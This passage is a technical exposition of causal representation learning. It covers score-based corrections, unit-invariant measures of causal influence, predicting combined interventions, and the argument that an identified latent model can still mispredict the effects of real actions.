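This is Tweedie's formula, which moves each reading towards values that are more common in the data. For example, if the true values and the noise are both standard normal, y has variance 2 and the slope is −y/2, so the best estimate is y/2. The method fits one slope function for each latent variable to the pooled data from all environments. Each function depends only on the readings for that variable and its parents in the known graph, and on whether the environment targets the variable.

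On the protein data, adding this correction to the algorithm roughly halved the median relative error in the latent values. But a version that ignored which condition each cell came from did about as well. Wu and colleagues suggest several reasons: the known targets cover only six of the 11 proteins, two conditions affect the same protein in different ways, and the standard network is an acyclic approximation of a system with feedback. In their fully simulated data, where the graph and the targets were correct, using the differences between environments did improve the estimates.

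## Does an identified model tell us what real actions would do?

Suppose the data meet the assumptions of a nonparametric theorem and the trained model fits the data exactly. The analyst then has an encoder for the arm and the light and knows that the arm affects the light, but doesn't know the scale of either variable. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that such a model cannot predict the exact outcomes of interventions. For example, it cannot predict how much brighter the light becomes when the arm moves one centimetre.

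Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Luigi Gresele and Sebastian Weichwald reply in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that this may be too strong. Gresele co-wrote both papers. If somebody places the arm so that the encoder returns 3, the model does predict the distribution of the encoder's other output. The two positions are compatible, because the model predicts exactly in its own units and lacks only the conversion to centimetres.

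### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Some quantities don't depend on units at all. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove this for the causal influence of Zᵢ on Zⱼ, which measures how much the joint distribution would change if somebody cut the arrow between them. After the cut, the mechanism of Zⱼ receives an independent copy of Zᵢ in place of the real one:

pⱼ^cut(zⱼ | other parents) = ∫ pⱼ(zⱼ | zᵢ, other parents) · pᵢ(zᵢ) dzᵢ

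Here pᵢ(zᵢ) is the overall distribution of Zᵢ, and all other mechanisms stay the same. The influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution and the cut one, which is the average of the log-ratio of their densities over undisturbed data. The unchanged mechanisms cancel, leaving

influence = E₀[log pⱼ(Zⱼ | all parents) − log pⱼ^cut(Zⱼ | other parents)]

In the running example, Z₂ = 2Z₁ + U₂ with standard normal Z₁ and U₂, so the cut mechanism is N(0, 5) and the influence is ½ log 5 ≈ 0.80. With a weaker bulb, Z₂ = Z₁ + U₂, the influence is ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35.

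The units of Zᵢ and Zⱼ don't affect the average log-ratio. By the change-of-variables formula, rescaling Zⱼ multiplies both densities in the log-ratio by the same factor, which cancels. Rescaling Zᵢ only relabels the values that the integral averages over. The log-ratio for each image therefore stays the same.

Influence measures the direct arrow, so it can be large even when two variables are independent. In the earlier example of exact cancellation, where Z₃ = 3Z₂ − 6Z₁ + U₃, the influence of Z₁ on Z₃ is ½ log 37 ≈ 1.81 if all the noise terms are standard normal.

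Coefficients of 2 and −2 give the same influence, so this measure doesn't show whether the arm brightens or dims the light. It also depends on how much the cause varies. If the arm's variance falls from 1 to 1/4 and the bulb stays the same, the influence falls to 0.35, as it does with the weaker bulb. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest comparing influences between experiments to find changes in the latent mechanisms. Anyone who does so also needs to check whether the distribution of the cause has changed, and this check works whatever scale the cause is measured on.

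The result also holds only if the model has recovered each variable separately. If the analyst has only soft interventions, the encoder may return Z₂ + cZ₁ instead of Z₂. The influence then becomes ½ log(1 + (2 + c)²), which can be any positive number.

### Predicting combined interventions without an encoder

An experimenter who has moved the arm and set the light separately may want to predict the effect of doing both at once. Zhang, Squires and colleagues made such predictions by first learning a latent model. Varıcı and colleagues show that the predictions can be made without learning one.

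Let p₀ be the density of the undisturbed observations, p_A the density after an intervention on the arm, and p_L the density after one on the light. The arm's intervention adds log p̃₁ − log p₁ to the latent log density, and the light's adds log p̃₂ − log p₂. Doing both replaces both mechanisms, so it adds the sum. The determinant cancels from log-ratios as usual, so the same is true of the observations:

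log p_AL(x) − log p₀(x) = [log p_A(x) − log p₀(x)] + [log p_L(x) − log p₀(x)]

Taking gradients gives the score function under the unseen combination:

score_AL = score_A + score_L − score₀

All three scores on the right come from observed data, and the formula contains no encoder or graph. The analyst can then generate new observations by Langevin sampling, which starts at a random point and repeatedly moves it in the direction of the score, adding a little noise each time. The same reasoning works for soft interventions and for more than two simultaneous interventions.

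For example, suppose one intervention draws the arm's position from N(1, 1) and another draws the light's brightness from N(0, 1). The log-ratios are

arm: z₁ − 1/2
light: 2z₁² − 2z₁z₂

Adding both to the undisturbed log density gives −(z₁ − 1)²/2 − z₂²/2, up to a constant. This is the correct log density, in which the arm follows N(1, 1) and the light independently follows N(0, 1).

The interventions must have different targets. If both act on the arm, one drawing it from N(1, 1) and the other from N(2, 1), the formula returns the score of N(3, 1), which matches neither intervention nor any sensible combination of them. The analyst can check for this problem by averaging the ratio p_A/p₀ over the other intervention's dataset. The average is exactly 1 when the targets differ, but e² ≈ 7.4 in this example.

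In practice, the combination may also produce observations that hardly ever occur in the available data. Suppose the arm and the light are independent and each intervention shifts its target by four standard deviations. Then only about 3 of every 100,000 images in the arm's dataset show the light as bright as its own intervention usually makes it. The estimated scores have to extrapolate to such images. A latent model could help because it makes the arm's log-ratio depend only on the arm, but only if its encoder also works on images unlike those it was trained on.

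Identification helps with predictions that the formula can't make, since the formula covers only combinations of interventions that somebody has already carried out. For example, to predict what happens if the arm stays in the left half of its range, the analyst must know which images show it there, and that takes an encoder that isolates the arm. The causal influence defined above also needs an identified model, because it refers to a cut that nobody has made.

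Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, give a general criterion for predicting unseen conditions. In their models, an attribute such as an intervention changes the latent distribution, and they take the log-ratio of each latent density to a reference density. If two models fit all the observed conditions, a map between their latent spaces matches these log-ratios. The two models make the same prediction for an unseen condition exactly when the same map also matches the log-ratios for that condition.

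If we combine two interventions with different targets, the new log-ratio is the sum of their individual log-ratios. The models already match on those, so they must also agree on the combination, even if one model's variables are mixtures of the other's. But identification isn't sufficient for every prediction, because a model can't give a log-ratio for a new experiment until someone decides which mechanisms the experiment changes.

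### Actions are not interventions

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* examines that decision. Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish actions, which people do in the world, such as turning a knob, from interventions, which replace mechanisms in a model, such as replacing p₁(z₁) by p̃₁(z₁). To predict the effect of an action, one needs a rule for which actions count as which interventions. They call this rule an interpretation. A model is interventionally valid under an interpretation if every action that counts as an intervention has the effect the model predicts for that intervention.

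They use a two-variable example to show that an identified model can fail this test. Below, Z₁ is the arm and Z₂ is the light, and both are normal with variance 1 throughout.

| Action | Mean of arm | Mean of light | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Push the arm | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Set the light | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Raise the voltage | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The true graph is Z₁ → Z₂, and the light's undisturbed mechanism is N(z₁/2, 3/4). Pushing the arm acts as a perfect intervention that draws Z₁ from N(1, 1), and the light's mean shifts by half as much as the arm's. Setting the light acts as a perfect intervention that draws Z₂ from N(1, 1). If the mixing is linear and the analyst has data from the first three rows, the theorem of Squires and colleagues identifies the model up to order and scale.

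Raising the voltage moves the arm by the same amount as the push did, but also directly brightens the light by 1/2. If every action that gives the arm the distribution N(1, 1) counts as an intervention on the arm, the model predicts a mean brightness of 1/2. The actual mean is 1, so the model is not interventionally valid, even though the data identified it and all the theorem's assumptions held.

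The theorem's assumptions cover only the actions in the training data, but validity also depends on the other actions people might take. If every possible action changes a single mechanism, an identified model is valid under this interpretation, and so is every rescaled or reordered version. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that none of these versions is more causal than the others.

### A rule that makes every model right

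One might object that raising the voltage is an intervention on both the arm and the light, since it changes the light's mechanism too, and that the model gives the right answer if we describe the action this way. But we need evidence for that description besides the light's failure to behave as the model predicted. Otherwise, no experiment could count against the model.

Jørgensen and colleagues make this precise by writing down the interpretation behind the objection. An action counts as a particular intervention if it meets three conditions:

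- It gives each target the new mechanism that the intervention specifies.
- It leaves every other mechanism unchanged.
- It creates no dependences that the graph excludes.

These conditions hold exactly when the action produces the distribution the model predicts for that intervention. Under this interpretation, every model that fits the undisturbed data is interventionally valid, so they call the interpretation circular.

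In the example, even a model in which the light moves the arm fits the data, both with and without the push. In the undisturbed data, the arm's mechanism is N(z₂/2, 3/4). When somebody pushes the arm, this mechanism becomes N(z₂/2 + 3/4, 3/4), and the light's mean rises to 1/2. In this model, the push is therefore an intervention on both variables, and the model reproduces its effect exactly. The identifiability theorem excludes this model only by assuming that the push acts on one variable.

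Could a better interpretation avoid the problem and still be reasonable in every respect? Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it could not, if "reasonable" includes these four requirements:

1. An action that produces the same distribution as an intervention counts as that intervention.
2. An action never counts as two interventions with different predicted distributions.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed.
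4. An action that creates dependences excluded by the graph doesn't count as any intervention.

Suppose an action that changes the distribution counts as some intervention d. The action's effect is consistent with the graph by requirement 4, so some intervention b reproduces it exactly, if necessary by replacing every mechanism. If we add b to the modeller's list, the action counts as b by requirement 1 and still counts as d by requirement 3. Requirement 2 then implies that b and d predict the same distribution, so the prediction for d was correct. Since this holds for any such action and intervention, the four requirements together leave only the circular interpretation.

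### Interpretations that an experiment can contradict

To make a model testable, one of the requirements has to go. Jørgensen and colleagues consider several possibilities.

If we give up the first requirement, we can adopt an interpretation in which only perfect interventions count. The model then fails if an action cuts one variable off from its parents while softly changing another. It also fails if somebody raises the voltage in the example, because this looks like a perfect intervention on the arm, but the light doesn't respond as predicted.

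Without the second requirement, an action can count as an intervention on a variable based only on how it affects that variable's mechanism, even if it also changes other mechanisms. The example first failed under this interpretation. The interpretation lets an experimenter reject a model when an action changes several mechanisms at once, but it can also rule out causal models of quantities that people find useful. In the earlier cholesterol example, it rules out every graph over total cholesterol and heart disease. If cholesterol is the cause, raising LDL by 1 should raise the heart disease score by 1/2, but the score rises by 2. If heart disease is the cause, an action that raises the score by 1 should raise total cholesterol by 1/6, but raising LDL by 1/2 raises the score by 1 and total cholesterol by 1/2.

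Giving up only the fourth requirement doesn't help much, because every model whose graph joins all pairs of variables remains valid. With two dependent variables, the arrow can therefore point either way. The paper also constructs an interpretation that violates only the third requirement, but Jørgensen and colleagues don't expect it to be useful.

Another approach violates the first two requirements by counting only the simplest action that would implement an intervention. If people take up smoking and also start exercising to protect their hearts, the change in their health doesn't show the effect of smoking. This approach wouldn't count that action, because taking up smoking alone is simpler. But "simplest" has to be defined outside the model, and whether the model is valid can depend on the definition.

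To show this, the paper describes an agent that chooses among six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left positions and one of the right positions give a reward. A model in which the side causes the reward predicts that going left succeeds two times out of three. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three left positions at random. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the agent always reaches the one left position without a reward, and the prediction is wrong.

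None of these interpretations guarantees that the arrow in a valid model points the same way as in the system that generated the data. In another of the paper's examples, Z₁ causes Z₂, but each of the four available actions changes both variables in a way that exactly imitates an intervention on one variable in the reversed model. Under the single-variable interpretation, only the reversed model correctly predicts the effects of all four actions. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that they fine-tuned the actions to achieve this, but the reversed model would still be more useful to somebody who could take only those four actions.

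In established fields, protocols and background knowledge settle most disputes about what an experiment changed, and Jørgensen and colleagues accept that successful science relies on them. Such conventions are much harder to apply to latent variables, since nobody knows what the variables are before training. When the intervention targets are unknown, the match between actions and interventions comes from the fitted model itself. Jørgensen and colleagues expect even less agreement about what an experiment changed when a language model proposes it and a human carries it out.

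The problem is easier to detect if the analyst reserves some actions for testing the model. In the example, the first three rows of the table already determine the model, given that the push and the light setting are perfect interventions on single variables. Data from raising the voltage would then show two changed mechanisms, so not every action in this system is a single-variable intervention. The test is fair only if the analyst states, before seeing each result, which intervention the reserved action is supposed to be. Even then, it can reveal bad assumptions only about the actions tried.

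### Variables from invariances, arrows from interventions

In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) argue that the assumptions behind identification are often less causal than they look, which may help explain why identification doesn't make a model valid for real actions. They derive 30 existing identification results as special cases of one framework, in which the analyst knows that certain datasets share some property of a group of latent variables. In two photographs of the same scene, the shared property may be the variables' exact values. In an interventional study, it may be their distribution, and in a time series, their distribution given the previous step.

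The encoder has to retain enough information about the observations and preserve the shared property. If every function that also depends on variables outside the group would break the property, the encoder recovers the group, though the variables within it may stay mixed. This argument doesn't require an intervention. Suppose the lights are dimmer in winter but the arm moves as it does in summer. The arm's distribution is the same in both seasons, and an encoder can use that whatever caused the lights to change. In a simulation, Yao, Rancati and colleagues found that methods designed for interventional data need only such an invariance, even if it doesn't come from a valid intervention.

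However, the condition on functions outside the group is hard to meet. In the running example with Z₂ = 2Z₁ + U₂, suppose an intervention draws the light from N(0, 1). The arm's distribution doesn't change, but neither does that of Z₂ − Z₁, which is N(0, 2) in both datasets. An encoder that returns Z₂ − Z₁ would therefore preserve the property without isolating the arm. A further dataset in which the light is drawn from N(1, 1) rules out this function, because the mean of Z₂ − Z₁ rises to 1. The theorem of Buchholz and colleagues doesn't need that dataset if there is also a perfect intervention on the arm, since it uses the full densities rather than only the distribution of one output.

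Yao, Rancati and colleagues separate recovering the variables from recovering the graph. Non-causal invariances can be enough to recover the variables, but recovering the graph often requires causal assumptions such as interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues would add that predicting the effects of actions also requires an interpretation.

Some uses of a representation need only the variables. Yao, Rancati and colleagues report better estimates of treatment effects in ecological experiments where the outcome must be read from high-dimensional recordings. In these experiments, researchers choose the treatment and record who received it, so the encoder only has to measure the outcome. They can estimate the treatment's effect without determining which latent mechanism it changed. The 2025 paper that introduced T-MEX similarly treats learned representations as measurements of latent variables.
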